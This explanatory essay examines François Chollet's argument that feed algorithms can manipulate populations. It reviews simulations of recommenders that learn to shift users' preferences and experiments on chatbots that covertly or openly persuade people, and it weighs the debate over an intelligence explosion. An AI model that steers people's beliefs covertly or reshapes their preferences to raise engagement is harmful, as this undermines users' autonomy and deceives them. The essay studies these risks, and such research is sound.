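# François Chollet's argument that manipulation by algorithms, not superintelligence, is the AI risk to worry about

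## Chollet's case that feeds can control minds

In March 2018 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that social media companies could use AI to steer the beliefs and behavior of whole populations. He thought this would not require superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. His concern was the feed algorithm, the software that chooses and orders what a user sees on a social network or video site. A company that runs one can watch how each person reacts and keep changing what it shows until the person reacts the way it wants.

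Chollet created Keras, a widely used open-source library for building neural networks, and had worked at Google since August 2015, according to VentureBeat. His site now describes him as a co-founder of Ndea, an AI research company, and of ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. The Cambridge Analytica scandal prompted him to make his argument in 2018. Facebook had just admitted that it knew in 2015 that the data firm, which assisted Donald Trump's election campaign, had improperly acquired information on 50 million Facebook users. Most critics treated the affair as a breach of privacy, but Chollet said in a Twitter thread of 21–22 March that privacy was the lesser problem. He published an essay, "What Worries Me About AI", on 28 March, four months after an essay denying that AI will improve itself into a superintelligence.

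### The argument in six premises

Chollet did not number his premises. The full thread is in National Herald's *Google staffer’s Twitter appeal to not help Facebook’s scary AI research*, and he restated the argument at more length in a 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*. Put together, they come to this:

1. Platforms observe people in detail. Facebook, in the words of the thread, "builds fine-grained psychological profiles of over two billion humans".
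2. Platforms also choose what people see: which articles, whose opinions, which friends' updates. They choose who sees a user's own posts as well. The influence adds up over years of exposure.
3. Observation plus action allows a behavior loop, in which a system observes a person, chooses what to show, observes the reaction and adjusts. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions by rewarding their results over time, can optimize such a loop.
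4. Human minds have fixed weaknesses that the loop can exploit. Chollet borrowed the word "vulnerabilities" from computer security. Software makers patch theirs, whereas those of the mind "never get patched".
5. Somebody has a motive to use it. Companies want profit, or whatever else they are pursuing, and some governments want control of their populations.
6. None of this needs superintelligence, or even very advanced AI.

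Premises 1 and 2 describe what a social network does and are hard to dispute. The argument depends most on premise 4, because a loop that can see everything and show anything still achieves little if people aren't swayed by what it shows them.

Chollet's best illustration of premise 4 is about who sees a user's own posts. Suppose that whoever controls the feed gets a user to state a political belief. To strengthen the belief, the controller shows the post only to people who agree, and their likes reinforce it. To get the user to drop the belief, the controller shows the post only to opponents, who attack. The user will at least think twice before posting something similar, and may come to doubt the belief. The controller doesn't have to forge any reactions, since they all come from real people.

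Chollet's claim that praise for a person's posts can strengthen a belief is plausible, but his claim that attacks can weaken one is less secure. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) cites field research in which exposure to the other side's content often made people more polarized, and it builds a simulation on that assumption. Reading opposing posts differs from being attacked for one's own, so the two claims could both be true. Still, attacks might harden the belief that the controller wanted to weaken. Chollet could reply that the loop needs no correct theory of psychology in advance, because it exists to find out which way a given person moves. That is a fair reply, but it means the system has yet to discover the "exploits" that the thread presents as known.

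In the thread, Chollet also said that mass control had not already happened because "we're really bad at AI", which is in tension with premise 6, that control does not need very advanced AI. Until 2015, he said, the whole industry targeted ads with logistic regression, a simple statistical method for predicting a yes or a no. Deep learning had reached feeds and ad networks only around 2016, and the bots of hostile states used little or no AI. Both claims can be true if control requires AI more advanced than logistic regression but well below human intelligence. In the 2019 interview, Chollet seemed to think the technology had reached that level, since he spoke of AI "even in its current state".

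If weak AI was what held mass control back, opinions should now be noticeably easier to move than when Chollet wrote in 2018, because the AI in feeds has long since passed that year's level. The social network X, for example, published the code of its feed algorithm in January 2026. According to PPC Land, its engineers had removed every hand-designed feature and instead used a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to rank posts. The transformer was built on the company's Grok model.

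### Control on purpose, and harm as a side effect

Chollet's thread is mostly about deliberate control, which requires somebody to put the desired opinion into the objective function, the quantity that an algorithm is built or trained to maximize. In the interview, Lex Fridman suggested that party allegiance would be an easy target because a platform can measure it, and so can optimize it and turn everybody into a Republican or a Democrat. Chollet agreed, but added that feed algorithms "do not have any explicit political goal today". A totalitarian government that took over a platform could give them one.

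In 2019, Chollet already found the feeds' actual goal harmful. They were designed to maximize engagement, which is measured user activity such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent. Material that provokes an emotional reaction gets more engagement, and much of that material is bad for public debate. False news has an advantage because its writers can make it as surprising and outrageous as they like. Feeds that maximize engagement can therefore promote such material even if nobody at the company intends it.

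A feed full of outrage shows that engagement is a poor goal, but it is easily mistaken for evidence that someone can make a chosen person hold a chosen belief. In the outrage problem as Chollet described it, the feed only has to pick whatever people already click on, without changing them.

However, a feed can also increase engagement by changing its users, which is where reinforcement learning matters. In an invented example, a politically neutral user clicks moderate items with probability 0.5 and extreme items with probability 0.4. Each extreme item shown turns a neutral user into a partisan with probability 0.2, and partisans click extreme items with probability 0.8. The system will show 20 items.

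If it always shows moderate items, it can expect 10 clicks. If it always shows extreme items, the user is still neutral at item $t$ with probability $0.8^{t-1}$, so the expected number of clicks is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{20}\left(0.8-0.4\cdot 0.8^{\,t-1}\right)\approx 14.0.$$

A system that counts only the next click shows a neutral user the moderate item, because its chance of a click is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the extreme item. The user stays neutral, so the system makes the same choice for the next item. A system that also counts later clicks shows the extreme item, even though its objective function includes nothing about politics. It accepts a slightly lower chance of a click now because a partisan user will click more later. This strategy is ahead on total clicks by the fourth item.

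The result depends on how easily people change and on how long the system can wait:

| Chance that an extreme item converts a neutral user | Items shown | Expected clicks, always moderate | Expected clicks, always extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 14.0 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100 | 125.4 |

When users are stubborn, even a system that plans ahead does best with moderate items if its horizon is short. Over a long horizon, it does better by converting them. So weak persuasion per item does not by itself remove the incentive to convert users, which fits Chollet's emphasis on "the span of many years". But the system would have trouble learning that an item shown today led to clicks months later, because the signals are very faint and delayed.

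### Simulations of feeds that change their users

A few years after the thread, Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this reasoning on simulated users. They called the effect "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations could not influence preferences. Their system gave each simulated user 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user they called "strong left" started with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing content and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two. Content from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on content from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

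The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. With left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session probing them with left-wing and centrist items. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, which these users seldom clicked and which pushed them further left. After that it showed left-wing items to these now more partisan users. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrist items to the centrist, whom recommendations could not shift in this model.

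A crude alternative to the manipulative strategy recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whatever had worked best, and it earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a further cause for concern, because repeated training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though a harmless one was available. But it also means that a company would have lost little by giving up the manipulation.

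In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one, which optimizes only for the next reaction. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the feed made convenient to hold. Some sets of preferences made users more predictable and so produced more engagement, and the long-horizon system shifted users toward one of these. Its engagement score was 7.49, against 5.71 for the myopic system. When the researchers evaluated the same recommendations by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon system scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99, which means the long-horizon system was engaging users with things they would not have cared for at the start. When the team added a penalty for shifting preferences, the long-horizon system's engagement fell to 5.28 and its score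 by the initial preferences rose to 6.21.

The myopic system shifted preferences too, though less. A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to change people, but it can still change them by accident. In the invented example, if neutral users clicked extreme items with probability 0.6, a one-step system would show those items and create partisans.

Both teams built worlds in which manipulation was possible, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup that would reward it. The simulations therefore support premise 3, that a behavior loop can lead to manipulation even when its reward looks innocent. They don't test premise 4, because both teams built in how easily users could be influenced.

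### Do real feeds look ahead?

Some feeds do use reinforcement learning, and the clearest published case is YouTube. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google launched first on YouTube's watch page and then on its home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. For each candidate video, the system estimates how much future reward a click would add, compared with the user leaving the page, and it includes later rewards from other parts of the site. It retrains continuously on the past few days of records. The reward measures users' satisfaction with what they watch, which is a better target than raw clicks, but like clicks it doesn't measure whether the system changed what satisfies them. The gains were modest: the first version beat the old hand-built formula by 0.21% on the main measure, and a better model of clicking added 0.66%.

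Other live tests support the same conclusion. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a trial on 40 million users of a video platform, in which a reinforcement learning system produced 15.81% more "long watches" (at least ten seconds) than a greedy one-step system. The reinforcement learning system planned over a single session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a method that plans over a much longer period, the whole relationship between a viewer and a creator. The method raised average watch time on the Chinese company Kuaishou's short-video feed by 0.131% and weekly retention, the share of users who come back, by 0.021%. It also raised revenue on a live-stream feed by 38.64%.

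Pinterest optimizes retention indirectly. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that optimizing it directly is hard because users' returns are rare, late and difficult to credit to any one recommendation. They instead looked for behavior within a session that predicts a return. Saving images and exploring deeply from one image to the next predicted returns, while shallow browsing was often misleading. Pinterest now rewards its ranking models for that deeper behavior on its home feed, in search and in notifications. Wang and colleagues still call full reinforcement learning difficult to deploy.

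X's ranking is closer to the one-step system in the example. xAI's *x-algorithm*, the published code, scores each post by a weighted combination of the engagements the model predicts for it. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, describe immediate feedback as the usual target across the industry. They also warn that the label "reinforcement learning" doesn't always mean a system maximizes long-term reward. In some deployed systems, including OneRec, it instead trains the recommender to agree with an existing ranking model.

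The loop that Chollet described in 2018 exists in some of the largest feeds, though it usually operates over a much shorter period than the years he had in mind. The companies report gains in watch time, retention, revenue and satisfaction. We can't tell from these numbers whether users found better videos or the feed changed their tastes, and Chollet's argument depends on the feed changing their tastes.

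### Why Facebook and not Google

Chollet aimed the thread at Facebook alone and asked AI researchers to refuse to work with it. The journalist Glenn Greenwald shared the thread with approval but added that Google, too, exploited AI with little oversight. Chollet objected, in replies that appear in Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018). He said Facebook was the only company that had an opaque algorithmic newsfeed as its product, had run large experiments on users' moods and opinions, was caught up in an election scandal and had morally bankrupt leaders. "Essentially nothing about the threat described applies to Google," he wrote. He thought the threat could apply to Twitter in principle but hardly did in practice. He said he had deliberately chosen to work at Google, and would have left Facebook in 2017 had he been there.

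The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind, so do a lot of other tech* called the distinction weak and said Chollet underestimated how hard it is to change people's minds. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, told Nautilus that search engines, like social networks, try to predict what will engage a person and use popularity to rank what they show.

The critics had the stronger argument. Chollet's list mixes two kinds of reasons. The experiments, the scandal and the quality of the leadership bear on premise 5, which concerns who is likely to abuse the power, and on that point he had a case in 2018. Premises 1 to 4 concern what the technology makes possible, and they apply to any company that observes people and picks what they see next. That description may not fit Gmail and Android, the products he offered as the opposite of Facebook, but it does fit YouTube, which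 Google also owns. On the published record, YouTube fits premise 3 even better than Facebook does. Wu and colleagues at Google list Meta, Facebook's parent company, among the firms that still combined their predictions with a hand-built formula after YouTube had moved to reinforcement learning.

Chollet made this distinction less sharply a year later. In the 2019 interview, while still at Google, he spoke about recommendation engines in general, and he used YouTube and Twitter as examples when he argued that users should be able to set a feed's goal themselves.

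## How far feeds and chatbots change opinions

Chollet's premise that a feed can exploit fixed weaknesses in the human mind soon drew an objection. In March 2018, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told The Verge that "persuasion is very difficult" and cited an estimate that seeing one more political ad shifts the partisan vote of about two people in 10,000. The article added that polarization had grown fastest among elderly Americans, who use the internet least, and that politics is part of people's identity in a way that a choice of brand is not.

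The ad estimate weakens Chollet's argument less than it seems to, because it concerns a single ad, and a feed makes thousands of choices for each user. If each of 1,000 exposures persuaded two in every 10,000 of the people not yet persuaded, and nobody changed back, the total would be $1-0.9998^{1000}$, or about 18% of the population. That is surely far too high, since the hundredth ad has less effect than the first, opponents advertise too, and people forget. Still, Nyhan and Chollet could agree on the effect of one exposure and disagree about whether the effects accumulate.

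### Experiments on real feeds

Nyhan later helped run an experiment on feeds themselves, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). During the 2020 US election, the researchers showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of posts ranked by the algorithm. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less incivility. But their views on issues, political knowledge and affective polarization (hostility toward the other party) did not change significantly.

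Two companion experiments had similar results. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) describes one in which researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. The users saw far less political news, but their attitudes did not change. In the other, users saw less content from like-minded sources. According to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, this changed neither how they rated the presidential candidates nor whether they believed false statements.

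If controlling the feed made it easy to control opinions, changes this large should have shifted them at least slightly. However, none of the three experiments tried to push opinion in a chosen direction, and critics have found other limits. One concerns the algorithm that Guess and colleagues used for comparison. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) relays a criticism by Bagchi and colleagues that Facebook had a temporary measure in place, which may explain why the algorithmic feed contained less untrustworthy material than the chronological one. Guess and colleagues may therefore have tested a version of Facebook's algorithm that showed less of this material than usual.

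In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the Integrity Institute argues that the 2020 feed experiments were also too small to test whether social media contributed much to the nationwide growth in affective polarization, though it sees other reasons for doubt. It puts the effect of the feed changes at less than 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), while affective polarization had grown by 1.1 standard deviations nationwide. As a hypothetical example, if feeds added 0.4 standard deviations over ten years at an even pace, three months would add 0.01, which these experiments could easily miss.

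A newer experiment found an effect by running the test in the other direction. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these, the ones who had to switch the algorithm on became more conservative on several questions:

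| Outcome, among users who started on the chronological feed | Effect of switching the algorithm on |
|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 percentage points |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 percentage points |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 percentage points |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12 standard deviations |
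| Partisanship and affective polarization | no detectable change |

Switching the algorithm off changed none of these. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those accounts and kept following them afterwards. Even in the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher. This would also explain the null result of 2020, because the algorithm had already affected which accounts users followed before researchers switched it off.

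That explanation is plausible but uncertain. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and they may react more strongly to the same posts. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. So the feed apparently made people who were already open to conservative messages more conservative on the news of the day, without changing anyone's party. This is a much smaller effect than in Lex Fridman's example of a platform that turns everybody into a Republican or a Democrat. The experiment cannot show whether anyone at X intended the tilt. It also measured an ordinary commercial feed, and one built to change opinions might have a larger effect.

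*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to a deliberate attempt to change opinions through a feed, an experiment run on X in the summer of 2024. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. A language model scored each political post for signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence. For some participants the extension pushed high-scoring posts far down the feed, and for others it inserted more of them.

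Participants who saw fewer such posts warmed toward the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more cooled by 2.5. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-run trend in American polarization. About three quarters of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience. The estimates are imprecise, with the lower end of both ranges close to zero, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so there is no measure of how long the changes lasted. But a small team with no access to X's systems shifted a chosen attitude in both directions within a week by reordering posts.

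### One conversation with an AI

Chollet was thinking of systems that select other people's posts. AI can now also write its own arguments, and it is very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models and human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

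Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chosen their own topics and had three weeks' notice increased agreement by 8.3 points. The AI increased it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible pound, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise funds for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

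The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

Experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest that AI persuades through facts and arguments. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced conspiracy beliefs by 11.6 points, about as much as one that did try. The effect was much weaker when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. But false claims can persuade too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine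 and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it, and the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and an instruction to give only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting conspiracies.

The AI in these experiments mostly exploited something more ordinary than the unpatched vulnerabilities Chollet describes. People respond to reasons, and they cannot check dozens of claims in 15 minutes. This makes them vulnerable to a liar, but other sources of information can correct the lies, so a controller would also have to keep those corrections from reaching people. A dominant feed could do some of that. The Verge's remark that Facebook would have to be people's only source of news is therefore partly right, though too strong.

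Nyhan had singled out high-profile candidates as a hard case, but AI can move opinion about them too. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of the political ads researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, that current models are more persuasive than standard campaign ads.

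Persuasive conversations can change what people do, as the donations show, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. We can therefore infer little from a ten-point shift in a survey about how many people would vote differently.

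### Whether a personal profile helps

Chollet's argument begins with platforms' detailed psychological profiles of users. If platforms' power to persuade comes from these profiles, messages that use personal data should persuade much better than generic ones, but so far they haven't. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of AI persuasion, including individually tailored messages and interactive conversation. All of them changed attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that tailoring or interaction had much more effect than a single generic message.

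A much larger experiment, with more than 42,000 people in Britain and 19 language models, had a similar result for tailoring. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that adapting the arguments to people's attitudes and demographics did little, whereas including more facts helped. The two experiments had different results for conversation, which in the British one was 41–52% more persuasive than a static message. If the British result is right, feeds are at a disadvantage to chatbots, because most of what they show is static.

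These findings weaken the claim that profiles give a persuader special power over the individual, but they are weaker evidence against Chollet's behavior loop. A language model given someone's age and party must predict which argument will work on them. A feed with years of records could test thousands of posts on that person and keep the ones that worked. A profile can also help a persuader decide whom to approach. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that this choice matters, since the feed on X changed the opinions of some groups and not others.

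### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Participants in these experiments had agreed to sit and read, which most people don't do outside the laboratory. Simon considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the targets replied. He also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads and then did worse than the polls had predicted, though this is weak evidence because so many other things affect an election.

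The low response rate is a much bigger problem for a campaign than for a platform, whose users already open the app every day. Tadepalli explicitly excludes the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. His evidence therefore weakens the case for worrying about a flood of persuasive bots, but it has little bearing on Chollet's scenario.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe an experiment that comes closer to that scenario than any other covered here. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried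 to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

The experiment resembles Chollet's scenario in three ways that the others mostly lack: the users did not know about the system's goal, they used the system in daily life, and it had weeks to work. If small covert pushes added up quickly, they should have done so here. Secrecy probably did not weaken the effect, because in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent and showing them its instructions made it less persuasive on all 60 policy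 issues tested. A likelier explanation for the weak result is that people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy, so the covert version had few chances to argue.

The ordinary algorithm on X moved political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, more than three times as much as a chatbot designed to change minds did in eight. This may be because a feed can show people political content without waiting for the subject to come up. The two figures come from different questions and different kinds of users, so the ratio is only suggestive, but it favors Chollet's view that the power lies in choosing what people see.

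Could eight weeks of almost nothing become something over years? It depends on how fast the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again after a median of ten months, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a shift in opinion fades at a constant rate $\lambda$ per month while covert argument keeps adding to it at a steady rate $c$, the shift after $t$ months is

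$$x(t)=\frac{c}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right),$$

which levels off at $c/\lambda$. The ten-month figures imply a $\lambda$ of about 0.19. A shift of 1 point after eight weeks would then level off at about 3.4 points, however long the campaign lasted. If nothing faded, the same campaign would gain 6.5 points a year and more than 30 in five years. Nobody has measured which is nearer the truth for covert persuasion, and the accounts that people followed on X are an example of a change that renews itself. A few points would be enough to decide a close election, but they would not amount to control of a population's beliefs.

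The chatbot also could not control who saw a user's own posts, which is the tool in Chollet's best illustration. Velez and colleagues tested argument by a machine. Approval and rejection by real people may work quite differently, and none of the experiments described here varied either.

### What the experiments do to the premises

The evidence supports a modest form of premise 4, that minds have weaknesses a feed can exploit. The results from X and the conversations with AI show that control over information can shift some people's opinions on some subjects by several points. The Facebook and Instagram experiments and the covert chatbot are evidence against the stronger claim that whoever controls information can choose what people believe. The X experiment changed opinions on the news but not partisanship, which would matter most to someone using a feed for political control.

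Platforms do observe people in detail, as premise 1 says, but the experiments on tailored messages make this less important. Gauthier and colleagues' finding about followed accounts supports the claim in premise 2 that influence adds up over years, while the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured weakens it. Premise 6, that none of this needs superintelligence, is well supported, because Piccardi and colleagues needed only a browser extension and a 2024 language model. Their experiment also bears on premise 5, which is about motive. Reordering the feed had no measurable effect on how much people used X, so a company might steer its users' opinions without losing business.

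These experiments hardly test premise 3, the behavior loop. Piccardi and colleagues applied a fixed rule to everyone in a group, and X's algorithm optimized for engagement. None of the studies tested a system that was built to instill a particular belief, learned from each person's reactions for years, and controlled who saw that person's posts.

Platforms already have much of what they need to run a long test. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a long-running experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. The researchers used the experiment to measure which politicians the algorithm amplified, and found that the algorithm favored the mainstream right in six of seven countries. They did not measure what users came to believe, which regular surveys of users with and without the algorithmic feed could have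 begun to show.

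## Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion, and the replies

Four months before his essay on feeds, Chollet argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, until AI had left human ability far behind.

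Chollet published his essay on 27 November 2017 as "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", but his site now lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak replied on their blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the best-known proponents of the idea of an intelligence explosion, answered the essay almost line by line.

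### Specialized minds and the "no free lunch" theorem

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average over every possible problem. For example, three coin flips can come out in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, the third flip is as likely to be heads as tails whatever the first two were, so no rule for predicting it can beat guessing.

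Aaronson, in *Quickies*, called the theorem trivial and said that using it to establish limits on AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky explained the objection in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The real world is full of regularities, unlike a random draw from all possible worlds, so a method that learns regularities can succeed in very many situations. His example is Laplace's rule for a coin of unknown bias, which gives the chance of heads on the next flip as $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$ after $M$ heads and $N$ tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about 0.67. The rule can learn any bias, and it does little worse than guessing if the coin is fair. It cannot learn that heads and tails alternate, which a person soon notices, so people are more general predictors than the rule.

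Chollet also doubted that a human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learned to drive cars and fly planes. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet made the point more mildly, saying that every intelligent system has some generality but specializes in some category of problems. That may well be true, but an intelligence explosion would need only a system that specializes in AI research.

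### Why geniuses don't take over the world

Chollet argued that if brainpower were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would solve the great open problems and gain exceptional power, which they mostly don't. In 2019 he gave the example of Einstein, who might have remained a patent clerk without the right problem at the right time. Chollet concluded that people's surroundings limit what they achieve more than their brains do.

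Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so comparing them reveals little about a mind with a hundred times the capacity or a million times the speed. He thought the gap between chimpanzees and humans was more informative, since nobody would infer from the cleverest chimpanzee that people cannot reach the Moon.

Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence on history, but added that a simulation of many average people, running at high speed, would still accelerate science. This is a better answer to Chollet than the chimpanzee comparison because it accepts his point about individuals. Einstein needed luck to meet his problem, whereas a company can run many copies of an AI and give each a different problem. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026)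 estimate that if AI reaches expert level at research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

### Civilization as the builder of AI

Chollet's next premise was that civilization, not any single mind, builds AI. He argued that much of the necessary intelligence lies outside brains, in books, computers and institutions. A superhuman AI would therefore be no more able to build its successor alone than a person would be to build an AI alone.

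Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had started from a large collection of human games, but AlphaGo Zero used none. It played against itself and within three days was far better than any human. If a system could overtake everything civilization had learned about Go, Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why another could not do the same for reasoning and research.

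Go is an unusually easy case, though. Its rules never change, simulating a game takes very little computation, and every finished game has a clear winner. AI researchers must run expensive experiments, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. AlphaGo Zero also ran on chips that it had not designed.

Chollet was right about who builds AI, but his conclusion also requires that AI contribute little to the work, which is no longer true. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People still do most of the work by the second measure, and civilization still supplies the chips and electricity.

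### Bottlenecks and the pace of science

Chollet's best argument is that whenever one part of a self-improving system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". His closest existing example was science, which produces better computers and instruments, which in turn help science. To illustrate the limits, he imagined a device whose engine adds more acceleration the faster it is already accelerating. Air resistance would eventually limit its speed, and even without air it could not exceed the speed of light.

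In science, Chollet's equivalents of air resistance are the growing amount researchers must learn, the time they spend coordinating, and the rising cost of equipment once others have done the easy experiments. Science therefore needs exponentially more people and computing power to progress at the same pace. He cited work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of past discoveries. By Chollet's account, the significance of discoveries per unit of time had stayed flat for a century or more.

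Yudkowsky pointed to world GDP, which has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. This refutes the claim in Chollet's essay that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor. But it does little to support an intelligence explosion, since an economy can grow exponentially at a few percent a year without anything like an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that science had not been accelerating in recent history, but he blamed human bureaucracies and thought a single AI would avoid the problem. Barak thought science was accelerating because scientists use its results to make further progress. He offered no measurements, and Chollet answered in 2019 that people who see exponential progress are usually counting papers and patents, which track how many people work in science.

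Some of the frictions Chollet describes apply only to humans. Every new physicist must learn physics from the beginning, while a company can copy a trained AI. Other frictions would remain. For example, an AI physicist would need a particle accelerator as much as a human one does.

Chollet also said in 2019 that he thought spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear, because people expect linear progress. This weakens his inference. If so, the linear trend partly reflects how much society chooses to invest, and it is a poor guide to what would happen if the number of researchers suddenly rose a thousandfold.

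### What separates a straight line from an explosion

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a growth model that makes the disagreement more precise. Leaving computing power aside for the moment, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{\varphi}L^{\lambda}.$$

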